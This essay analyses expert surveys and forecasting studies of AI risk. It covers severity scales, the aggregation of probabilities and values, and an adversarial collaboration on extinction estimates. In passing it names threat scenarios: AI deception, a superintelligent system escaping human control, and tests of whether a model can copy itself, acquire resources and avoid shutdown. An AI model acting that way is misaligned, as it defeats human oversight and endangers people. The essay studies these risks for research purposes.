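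One expert gave discrimination by AI systems 70 points for substantial harm, 30 for severe harm and none for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues averaged such answers across experts and didn't require the panel to agree. They report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, but an average can't show that disagreement. For example, ten experts' answers average 21.5% whether all ten say 21.5% or seven say 5% and three say 60%.

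### Five risks in different orders

The paper ranks risks by mean severity. *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains that this is calculated by numbering the severity levels from 1 to 5, multiplying each number by the level's probability, and adding the results. For the expert on discrimination, this gives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, which is close to the scores of the top-ranked risks even though this expert gave catastrophe zero probability.

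Five risks had the highest means. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm, for example through deception or weapons design, whether or not anyone intends it. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause such harm. "Competitive dynamics" covers races that push developers to release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" covers AI concentrating wealth and control in a few hands. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread without anyone intending it.

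| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Mean severity if no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 3.08 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 3.09 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 3.13 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 3.19 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 3.21 |

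The five risks are practically tied on mean severity, with 0.05 points between the highest and the lowest. Dangerous capabilities scores about 1.7 times as high as false information on chance of catastrophe. The last column is calculated from the other two by removing the catastrophe points from the mean and averaging what is left. It ranks false information first and dangerous capabilities last. This reversal is mostly arithmetic, because when two risks have nearly the same mean, the one with fewer points on catastrophe must have more on the levels just below.

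The intervals show how much each average might change with a different sample of experts. If the groups of raters were independent, the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information would be too large to be due to chance, but dangerous capabilities would not clearly differ from the three risks in between. The experts had read each other's answers, so their ratings aren't fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

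The study's website may give a different impression than the paper does, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* by default sorts the risks by chance of catastrophe.

MIT FutureTech also plots the chance of substantial or worse harm. The averages in the table imply that this chance is at least (m − 2 − c)/2, where m is the mean severity and c is the chance of catastrophe. The chance equals this minimum if every point not on catastrophe is on "severe" or "minor". The minimum is 64% for dangerous capabilities and 66% for false information, and the actual figures could be anywhere from there to 100%. The averages therefore don't determine which of the five risks ranks first on this measure, but they show that the panel thought all five were more likely than not to cause substantial or worse harm.

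This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a total financial loss of $1 million is enough for a risk to count as "substantial". PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes a panelist who called the question about jobs "severely flawed" for this reason. If 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 lost a year's work to AI, the damage would already be $10 million, even if everyone else was better off.

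### What a five-point scale does to deaths

Each step up the scale adds one point, but the number of deaths grows far faster. Suppose a minor harm kills nobody, a typical substantial harm kills 10 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 10 million. A risk that is equally likely to cause minor or catastrophic harm has the same mean severity, 3.5, as one that is equally likely to cause substantial or severe harm. But the first has 5 million expected deaths and the second about 5,000.

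Ranking risks by mean severity is like using an exponent k close to 0 in f × Nᵏ, the formula that imitated the three disciplines' methods. A catastrophe gets 5 points and a substantial harm gets 3, so the catastrophe counts only 1.67 times as much even though it kills a million times as many people. An exponent of about 0.04 would give the same ratio. Although the experts considered severity carefully, the averaging removed most of its effect on the ranking.

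The order also depends on how many points a catastrophe gets, and the experts' answers don't establish that 5 is the right number. If a catastrophe got 10 points instead, dangerous capabilities would score 4.57 and false information 4.08, and all five risks would rank in order of their probability of catastrophe. If it got 4, the same as severe harm, competitive dynamics would come first and false information second, while dangerous capabilities would tie with weapons for last.

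With the death tolls assumed above, expected deaths over the five years are about 2.15 million for dangerous capabilities and 1.28 million for false information. Severe harm contributes fewer than 9,000 deaths to either total, so the risks again rank in the order of their catastrophe probabilities.

But using the same toll for every catastrophe is a large assumption, since the top level covers everything from just over a million deaths to human extinction. If 1 in 100 catastrophes from dangerous capabilities killed all 8 billion people, that would add about 17 million expected deaths. If only 1 in 10 catastrophes from false information killed anyone, the expected deaths from that risk would fall to about 130,000. With both changes, dangerous capabilities would have more than 100 times the expected deaths of false information, even though no expert's answer had changed.

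### With mitigations

The ranking changes again if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, because every risk becomes less severe but by different amounts. The chance of catastrophe falls to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, to 11% for power centralization and to 7% for competitive dynamics. Environmental harm, which isn't among the five risks with the highest means under business as usual, is also at 12%, and inequality and unemployment is at 11%. PPC Land reports 17% for environmental harm under business as usual, so precautions would cut that risk by less than a third, compared with well over half for competitive dynamics.

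These reductions are more useful than the severity ranking to a government with a budget, but they leave out cost. Saeri and colleagues also warn that a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. They described the precautions in one sentence, so one expert may have pictured audits and another an international treaty.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A risk counted as catastrophic if it could kill a million people, but losses of more than $100 billion were also enough, as were a "total surveillance state", global democratic collapse or the loss of power in several countries at once. According to MIT FutureTech, if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were told to use whichever gave the highest level, so a risk had to meet only one of ten thresholds to reach the top level.

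The financial limit is probably the easiest to reach. If 20 million people each lost $5,000 to AI-aided fraud between 2025 and 2030, the total would be $100 billion, although no single fraud would be remarkable. Saeri and colleagues first set the limit at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test, partly because some of the risks on the list already cost more than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale. Severe losses end at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level.

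The experts may have differed on whether to add up small losses. They estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years, which could mean the worst single event or the total. One panelist who wrote about discrimination clearly used totals and predicted that precautions would struggle to keep the damage below $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate comes to $100 billion. The expert who gave discrimination no catastrophe points may have had the same facts in mind but not added up the losses.

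The limits for deaths and money don't match either. If a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $100 billion, each death counts for $100,000. The British safety regulator's guidance valued preventing a death at £1.65 million, well over ten times as much. More strangely, a privacy breach affecting two million people counts as severe, the same level as killing hundreds of thousands, while election interference with widespread misinformation counts as minor. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and say that fixing this would take a separate study. They adapted the best existing scale they could find, and any scale covering both privacy and mass death would involve some awkward comparisons.

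This matters for the study's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say that would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. A 10% chance of a million deaths would exceed any tolerability limit that engineers use, but a 10% chance of losing $100 billion is much less alarming, given that Hurricane Katrina cost more.

It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. In a comment on the forum post where Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the results, Vasco Grilo asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered all sources of risk. If they would differ little, AI may just have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. A panelist similarly asked, about unequal performance across groups, whether the survey covered total harm or harm compared with a world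 without AI. For fraud, the two readings could give very different answers, because criminals stole billions before language models existed.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The fraud case shows that a harm can be both frequent and catastrophic, though people often contrast the two, as the four-hazard example did. Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related but stronger claim in her 2024 paper on two types of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk leads to catastrophe through an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic instability. Together, these disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

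Kasirzadeh's argument depends on the harms interacting, because a large total isn't enough. The world economy could absorb $100 billion of fraud, and another $100 billion would not by itself threaten anyone's survival. But fraud might make people distrust banks and official messages, and that distrust might make it harder to respond to a cyberattack.

Interaction between risks can greatly change the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a society can survive any four of six disruptions but not five, and each has a 20% chance of happening in a given decade. If they are independent, the chance that at least five happen in that decade is about 0.16%. If a common cause makes all six happen together, the chance is 20%. Someone who rated the six disruptions one at a time would give the same ratings in both cases.

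The Delphi survey has this limitation because it asked about 24 risks separately. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the results into one figure. Treating 18 risks at 10% each as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every category referred to the same few disasters, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely category.

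Some categories are also causes of others. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's main researchers, as calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a race between companies leads one of them to release a model that helps someone build a weapon, the resulting deaths fall under three of the top five risks. Ranking competition fourth by chance of catastrophe could therefore mislead a government, because slowing the race might reduce several of the other risks too.

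Accumulative risk gives researchers who study present harms and those who study existential risk a reason to care about each other's subjects. But it doesn't show that any particular harm is contributing to a collapse. Anyone who wants to rank biased hiring software or romance scams near the top of a list of existential risks would still need evidence of the links between them and a collapse.

### Counting concerns

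Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

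Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, came 8th by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks that were prominent in their minds, or may have cared about harms that the severity scale didn't fully capture. The scale gives some support to the second explanation, because it has columns for property damage and toxic content but none for loneliness or lost skills. An expert who worried about those would have had no obvious place to record them. Different people also answered the two questions, since only the 111 experts who said they knew about overreliance rated its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern.

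A ranking by count depends heavily on how finely the list divides concerns. Disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality are separate entries, although both involve people believing things that aren't true. A single entry covering both would have come first, unless more than three-quarters of the experts who chose the loss of a shared reality also chose disinformation. Weapons and cyberattacks share the entry that did come first, and would probably have ranked lower if listed separately.

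Researchers at University College London coded the concerns stated by nearly 4,000 researchers and ranked them only by number of mentions. With that many people, sampling error is small, but the coders have to decide which remarks belong together, and each decision can move a concern up or down. Counting mentions also doesn't measure how likely or severe people think a harm is. If 1,200 researchers mentioned misinformation as a nuisance and 200 mentioned extinction as a likely outcome, misinformation would rank higher, with six times as many mentions. The result would be the same if the 1,200 thought misinformation would destroy democracy and the 200 thought extinction was barely possible.

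Such a ranking helps show what a profession talks about, but unlike an incident count, it isn't evidence that AI has harmed anyone.

### Who rated what

Members of the Delphi panel had at least two years' relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on its risks and to answer three rounds of questions about them, so the panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general. About 79% of the panel were from Europe or North America, and only 4% of those who named an employer type worked at a frontier AI company.

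Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, which narrowed the selection further. Environmental harm had 34 raters and lack of transparency had 163, so with the same spread of opinion, the interval for environmental harm would be more than twice as wide. The groups may also have used the severity labels differently. If environmental specialists use the word "catastrophic" more readily than computer scientists do, environmental harm would rank higher even if everyone agreed about the facts. Asking every expert to rate the same few risks would help detect this.

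Nobody has tested whether these experts' probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Superforecasters tend to give lower probabilities for extreme outcomes. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but that is a loose check, since a tenth of the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would be about 2%. Even if dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe by the end of the forecast period in September 2030, that would be only weak evidence about the panel's accuracy, because its own estimate implies a 78.5% chance of that outcome.

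## Why a ranking does not show whether values or probabilities differ

Saeri and colleagues asked their experts for probabilities, but people who argue about AI hazards often give only a ranking. In the four-hazard example, extinction ranks above faulty advice by expected deaths, at 8,000 a year against 500. The order reverses if the probability of extinction is more than 16 times lower, or if the severity exponent is below about 0.88. If a colleague ranks faulty advice above extinction, the ranking alone doesn't show whether she thinks extinction is less likely or gives less weight to large death tolls.

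Two people can also produce the same ranking from very different values and probabilities. Someone who counts only people now alive and accepts the example's probability of 1 in a million a year ranks extinction above faulty advice. Someone who also counts 10 trillion future lives but puts the probability at 1 in 10 billion a year expects a loss of 1,000 lives a year, and ranks the two harms in the same order. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000.

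A longer list helps only if the observer already knows what probabilities people have in mind. Any order is compatible with any severity exponent k, because the observer can give a hazard any score s by assuming its frequency is s/Nᵏ. Some combinations are absurd. A person with an exponent of 2 who ranked faulty advice above extinction would have to think extinction less likely than 1 in 128 quadrillion a year. An observer can reasonably dismiss that possibility, but only by knowing something about people's beliefs that can't be learned from the ranking.

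Whether people disagree about values or probabilities matters because evidence can correct a probability more easily than a value. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) points out that tastes cannot be wrong, but when people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken.

### Trading probability against utility

The same problem affects choices in general. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a version of the theorem that people whose choices are consistent act as if they are maximizing expected utility. His version seemed to let an observer work out a person's probabilities from their choices alone.

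Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that it doesn't. Suppose the world can turn out in two ways, called states, to which a person gives probabilities p₁ and p₂. An option that leads to outcome x₁ in one state and x₂ in the other has the value

p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂)

where u is utility. Now take any other probabilities, q₁ and q₂, that are above zero and add up to 1. Multiply each utility by the old probability divided by the new one:

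q₁ × (p₁/q₁) × u(x₁) + q₂ × (p₂/q₂) × u(x₂)

The new probabilities cancel out, so every option has the same value as before and the person makes the same choices. The only change is that an outcome's utility now depends on the state in which it occurs, which economists call state-dependent utility.

For example, one person might give an AI disaster a probability of 10% and value emergency supplies equally whether or not it happens. Another might give it a probability of 1% but think supplies matter 11 times as much if it happens. The two would make identical choices, including buying the same amount of food and water at any price.

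Baccelli adapts an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning $100 if a certain event happens and winning $100 if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think the event has a probability of one half. But suppose a dollar will buy one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. If it is a euro that is worth the same to her either way, she is comparing 100 euros with 50, and her indifference implies a probability of one third. None of her choices show which currency has constant value to her, so they don't show which probability she assigns to the event.

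Savage's theorem gives a single set of probabilities only if the observer assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state of the world. The economist Edi Karni calls this assumption a convention because it doesn't affect what anyone chooses. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes finding a person's probabilities and relative utilities as a single problem, so an observer who assumes one has also fixed the other.

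### Bets on a disaster

The game theorist Robert Aumann sent Savage a case that shows how the convention can mislead. Mrs. Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs*, Baccelli (2015) imagines that her husband is a surgeon and that she wants to infer his opinion of her chances from the bets he would accept. Suppose he thinks her chances are even but would enjoy money only half as much without her. He would then value a ticket that pays if she survives at twice as much as one that pays the same amount if she dies. An observer who assumes that money matters equally to him either way would conclude that he gives her a two-thirds chance of survival.

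If nothing would matter to Mr. Smith after his wife's death, he would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out when she dies. The observer would conclude that he considers her death impossible. Extinction creates this problem for everyone. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone next year would refuse to pay for a ticket on extinction, and so would someone certain that it never will.

Some kinds of state-dependent utility show up in choices. Suppose Mr. Smith's wife is ill, and he would become more cautious with money as a widower, so that x dollars would have a utility of only √x instead of x. He might prefer a $100 bet on her unusually quick recovery, which he thinks has a 10% chance, to a $100 bet on her death, which he thinks has a 50% chance (10 units of expected utility against 5). With $9 at stake, he would prefer the bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). An observer who saw this reversal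 could tell that his bets don't simply follow his beliefs. If he would instead enjoy every dollar half as much as a widower, his preference would be the same at every stake, and the observer would see no reversal.

Savage answered by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "$100 and she has died" is a different outcome from "$100 and she has recovered". Baccelli objects that Savage's method would require Mr. Smith to evaluate impossible options, such as one that delivers "$100 and she has recovered" even if she dies.

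*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) notes that an insurer can use either description if it only wants to predict which policies people will buy. But an observer who wants to learn what people believe can reasonably assume state-independent utility only if those people have no stake in which state occurs, and everyone has a stake in human extinction. There may still be a fact about which description is right. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions can lead to the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

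Choices can reveal more when people can influence what happens. The economist Jacques Drèze thought choices reveal probabilities precisely only in this situation, though Baccelli argues that influence isn't necessary if people depart from expected utility in certain ways. AI policy partly fits Drèze's case because safety research might make extinction less likely. If a government will pay at most $10 billion to lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point, it values avoiding extinction at $1 trillion. But an outsider sees only the $10 billion. If the government expected that money to lower the probability by a tenth of a point, it would value avoiding extinction at $10 trillion.

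### Six kinds of people and four even splits

Economists have run into the same difficulty in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. But a selfish proposer might also offer half for fear of rejection.

*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) works out what six types of proposer would offer. Three types want only to maximize their own payoff, and the other three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the types differ in how they expect the chance of acceptance to rise with the offer. The table shows their best offers out of $100.

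| Expected chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish, so an experimenter who sees a $50 offer can't tell whether the proposer is fair-minded. A $25 offer would be more informative, but only because the list has just six types.

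Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that everyone's expectations are correct, so they only have to infer preferences. Manski finds this implausible. Students deciding whether to go to college, for example, would have to know how much it will raise their earnings, and even labor economists disagree about that. An analyst who made the same assumption about AI researchers would attribute every difference between their rankings to a difference in values.

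### The swap test

An analyst who knows two people's probabilities and values can use the swap test to find which difference changes the order. The analyst recomputes one person's ranking with the other's probabilities, and then separately with the other's values.

Suppose Ana gives extinction a yearly probability of 1 in a million and uses a severity exponent of 1. Ben's probability is 1 in 10 million and his exponent is 0.93. The table gives the score for extinction under each combination of probability and exponent. Faulty advice scores 500 in every case.

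| | Ana's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's exponent (1) | 8,000 | 800 |
| Ben's exponent (0.93) | about 1,620 | about 162 |

Ana ranks extinction first and Ben ranks faulty advice first. Extinction would still rank first for Ana if she adopted only Ben's probability (800 against 500) or only his exponent. She would have to adopt both to reach his ranking, so neither difference alone explains why they disagree.

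The test gives a different result for Ben. If he adopted either Ana's probability or her exponent, extinction would move above faulty advice. An analyst who tested only Ana would conclude that neither difference was enough to change the order, and one who tested only Ben would conclude that either was, so the analyst has to test both. New evidence about the probability of extinction could change Ben's ranking without any change in his values, but evidence that persuaded Ana to accept Ben's estimate would not change hers.

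When the differences are larger, either one alone can change the ranking. Cleo thinks extinction has a probability of 1 in 100 million a year and uses an exponent of 0.8. Ana's score for extinction falls to 80 with Cleo's probability alone, and to about 84 with Cleo's exponent alone. Either change is enough to put faulty advice first. Persuading Cleo to accept Ana's probability would therefore not change Cleo's ranking, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 100.

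The share of Ana and Ben's disagreement that comes from probabilities depends on how it is calculated. Replacing Ana's probability with Ben's first lowers the score from 8,000 to 800, which is 92% of the total drop to 162. Replacing her exponent first lowers the score to 1,620, so the change in probability accounts for only 19% of the total drop. Ratios don't depend on the order of replacement, because Ben's probability always divides the score by 10 and his exponent always divides it by about 5. On a logarithmic scale, probability then accounts for 59% of the gap. But a percentage doesn't show that both changes were needed to reverse the ranking. That required dividing the score by 16, which neither change does alone, though together they divide it by about 49.

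The swap test also assumes that people combine probability and severity as the formula does. If Ben ignores any hazard that has never occurred, changing his probability or exponent in a spreadsheet will reveal little about what would change his mind.

### Agreement for different reasons

Two people can agree on a ranking but disagree on the facts. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement based on conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity". His paper *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that such agreement gives a government no reason to do what everyone wants.

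His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer, rapidly modernizing one. Everyone in the poor country wants the bridge. Some expect it to bring in foreign goods and customs that will replace the old way of life, and they welcome this. Others want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

Some invented numbers make the conflict clearer. The modernizers think there is an 80% chance that the bridge will transform the country. They value transformation at 10 and mere convenience at −5, because more comfort would help the old way of life survive. The traditionalists think the chance is only 20%, and value transformation at −10 and convenience at 5. Compared with no bridge, which scores 0, the bridge is worth

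- to modernizers: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7
- to traditionalists: −0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 2

If the groups swapped probabilities, both would oppose the bridge, with values of −2 and −7. The modernizers support it only if the chance of transformation is above one third, and the traditionalists only if it is below one third, so at least one group supports the bridge only because it has the probability wrong.

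Such cases are common in theory. Mongin shows that under Savage's conditions, two people will have infinitely many spurious agreements if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, mentions another familiar case, in which two countries both choose war because each is confident of winning.

People can agree for conflicting reasons even when nothing is uncertain. In another version of Mongin's example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and tolerates the second, while the other group does the opposite. Swapping the groups' probabilities would not reveal this disagreement, because it is entirely about values.

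Experts on climate policy provide a real example. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015) surveyed 197 academics who had published on the social discount rate, the rate at which a society should discount future benefits. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Groom, 2023) reports a later survey of philosophers. The philosophers strongly supported a rate of 2%, as most economists did, but the two groups had important differences over how to bring ethics into climate policy. Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

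A standard formula shows how one rate can hide such differences:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Someone who rejects pure time preference can reach 2% by setting η at 1 and expecting 2% growth. Someone else can reach it with 1% pure time preference, the same η and 1% growth. They recommend the same rate even though they disagree about both ethics and future growth.

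But agreement for different reasons isn't always fragile. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose that a unanimous preference should count only if everyone would still have it under at least one shared set of beliefs. The bridge fails this condition because no single probability would lead both groups to support it. The two people who ranked extinction first at the start of this section pass, because both would still rank it above faulty advice if they both accepted a probability of 1 in a million. But if they both accepted 1 in 10 billion, the one who counts only living people would expect less than one death a year from extinction and would rank faulty advice above it.

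Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, likewise argue that society need not endorse every unanimous choice. Their rule requires society to do so only when the choice involves no disputed beliefs.

Even when people agree on a probability, their combined information can show that it is wrong. Mongin describes an urn in which most balls are black and the rest are white. Suppose one in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back, and then estimate the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90%. If both say 10%, both must have drawn white, so the total is two and certainly even, but averaging their estimates would still give 10%.

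*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance". If the two people heard each other's answers, each would realize what the other had drawn and correct their own estimate. This is an argument for Delphi surveys like the one by Saeri and colleagues. However, AI experts' evidence is much more complicated than the color of a ball, and they may not be able to tell what someone else knows from a percentage.

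### Questions that separate probability from value

According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), the proposed solutions to the identification problem rely on data well beyond people's choices. For AI hazards, a survey could collect this data with three kinds of questions.

The most direct way to find out whether values or probabilities differ is to ask people for their probabilities. Manski reports that economists have increasingly done this since the early 1990s, for events such as losing a job or becoming a victim of crime. He suggests letting people give a range if they can't settle on a single number. An AI survey would have to define each event and its time horizon precisely, since an expert who gives "catastrophe" 10% and one who gives "extinction" 1% may not disagree at all. Economists have traditionally preferred bets to verbal answers, because a bet is supposed to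 show the beliefs that people will act on. But bets on extinction are worthless, so researchers have little choice but to ask.

The survey also has to ask how bad each outcome would be if it were certain to happen, so that beliefs about its likelihood don't affect the answer. One such question is how many separate accidents, each killing one person, would be as bad as a single accident that kills 10,000. If the answer is m, the severity exponent is log m / log 10,000. Ana would answer 10,000, and Ben would answer about 5,200. Few people could give answers this precise, so it would be hard to tell an exponent of 0.93 from one of 0.88 in a survey, although that difference can change which hazard ranks first.

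An exponent estimated from industrial accidents may also not apply to extinction. Ben's exponent implies that the deaths of all 8 billion people are only as bad as about 1.6 billion separate deaths, and he might reject this once he saw it. Someone else might treat 10,000 deaths in one accident as no worse than 10,000 separate deaths, but think extinction far worse than 8 billion separate deaths because it would also prevent future generations. The survey should therefore ask about extinction directly and say whether future people count. It could follow Drupp and colleagues, who asked experts for each component of the discount rate rather than only the final figure.

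In the remaining questions, people rank hazards using probabilities that the researcher supplies. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler 1980) introduced the idea with the example of a football fan who will go to the stadium only if the forecast chance of rain is below 10%, and will otherwise watch the match at home. He can say this before seeing a forecast, whatever he thinks the weather will be. If he maximizes expected utility, his answer shows that, compared with watching at home, he loses nine times as much utility by getting wet at the stadium as he gains by being there on a dry day.

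A survey could similarly tell everyone that faulty advice kills 500 people a year, then ask which hazard is worse at progressively lower probabilities of extinction. Ana would switch her answer from extinction to faulty advice when that probability fell to about 1 in 16 million, and Ben when it fell to about 1 in 3.2 million. Both are given the same probabilities, so if they accept them, the difference must come from their values.

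People may find it hard to answer as if they believed a probability they think is wrong. Baccelli doubts that preferences under such hypothetical beliefs always have a clear practical meaning, especially when they require comparing options with conflicting probabilities for the same event. Choosing between preventing extinction and preventing faulty advice is such a comparison, because only one option changes the probability of extinction. Karni and Schmeidler reply that people make similar choices in ordinary life, such as when a traveler cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land.

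Respondents may also fill in details that the researcher left out. Weber, in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"*, points out that any scenario a researcher describes is always incomplete. If people are told only that extinction has a probability of 1 in a million, one might imagine everyone dying suddenly and another might imagine a century of war and famine first. They could then give different rankings because they pictured different events, even if they shared values.

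Asking all three kinds of questions lets researchers check the answers against one another. Ben estimates the probability at 1 in 10 million, which is below the point at which he would switch, so he should rank faulty advice first when nobody supplies a probability, and he does. If he had estimated 1 in a million and still ranked faulty advice first, his stated probability and values would not explain his ranking. The researchers would then need to find out whether he had misunderstood a question or thinks a hazard with no record doesn't belong in the ranking.

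## What studies of AI risk disputes have found

Researchers have studied disputes over AI risk by asking people to estimate probabilities, analyzing their arguments and surveying their beliefs. Most of these studies compare people who fear an AI catastrophe with people who don't, rather than catastrophic-risk researchers with engineers or social scientists.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. A total of 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI and biology forecast threats to humanity and had incentives to share arguments that might persuade the others.

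Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a less extreme AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts' estimate was therefore about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction, and less than six times for catastrophe. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much larger for AI. Neither group changed the other's views much.

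Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could do so in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. Others suspected that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. The institute set up a second study partly to test these explanations.

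### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the results in 2025. Eleven of the 22 participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organizers expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them. The organizers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how common either view is.

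The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

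| Forecast | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first estimate) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
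| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small convergence on existential catastrophe overstates how much the participants persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarize the opposing arguments well, which is evidence that they had not simply misunderstood each other. Little persuasion may be normal in this kind of study. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars from other collaborations said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated.

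Participants mainly had to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organizers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents' estimates by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

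It is hard for any single question to do much better. Suppose a concerned participant at 20% would move to 35% if METR found these abilities and to 5% if it didn't, while a skeptic at 0.12% would move to 0.2% or 0.04%. The gap between them would become either 34.8 points or about 5 points. If both think the two answers are equally likely, the expected gap is 19.88 points, the same as before. Unless an answer would leave the skeptic with the higher estimate, the gap can shrink on average only if the two disagree about how likely each answer is. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that if a question could settle most of the disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

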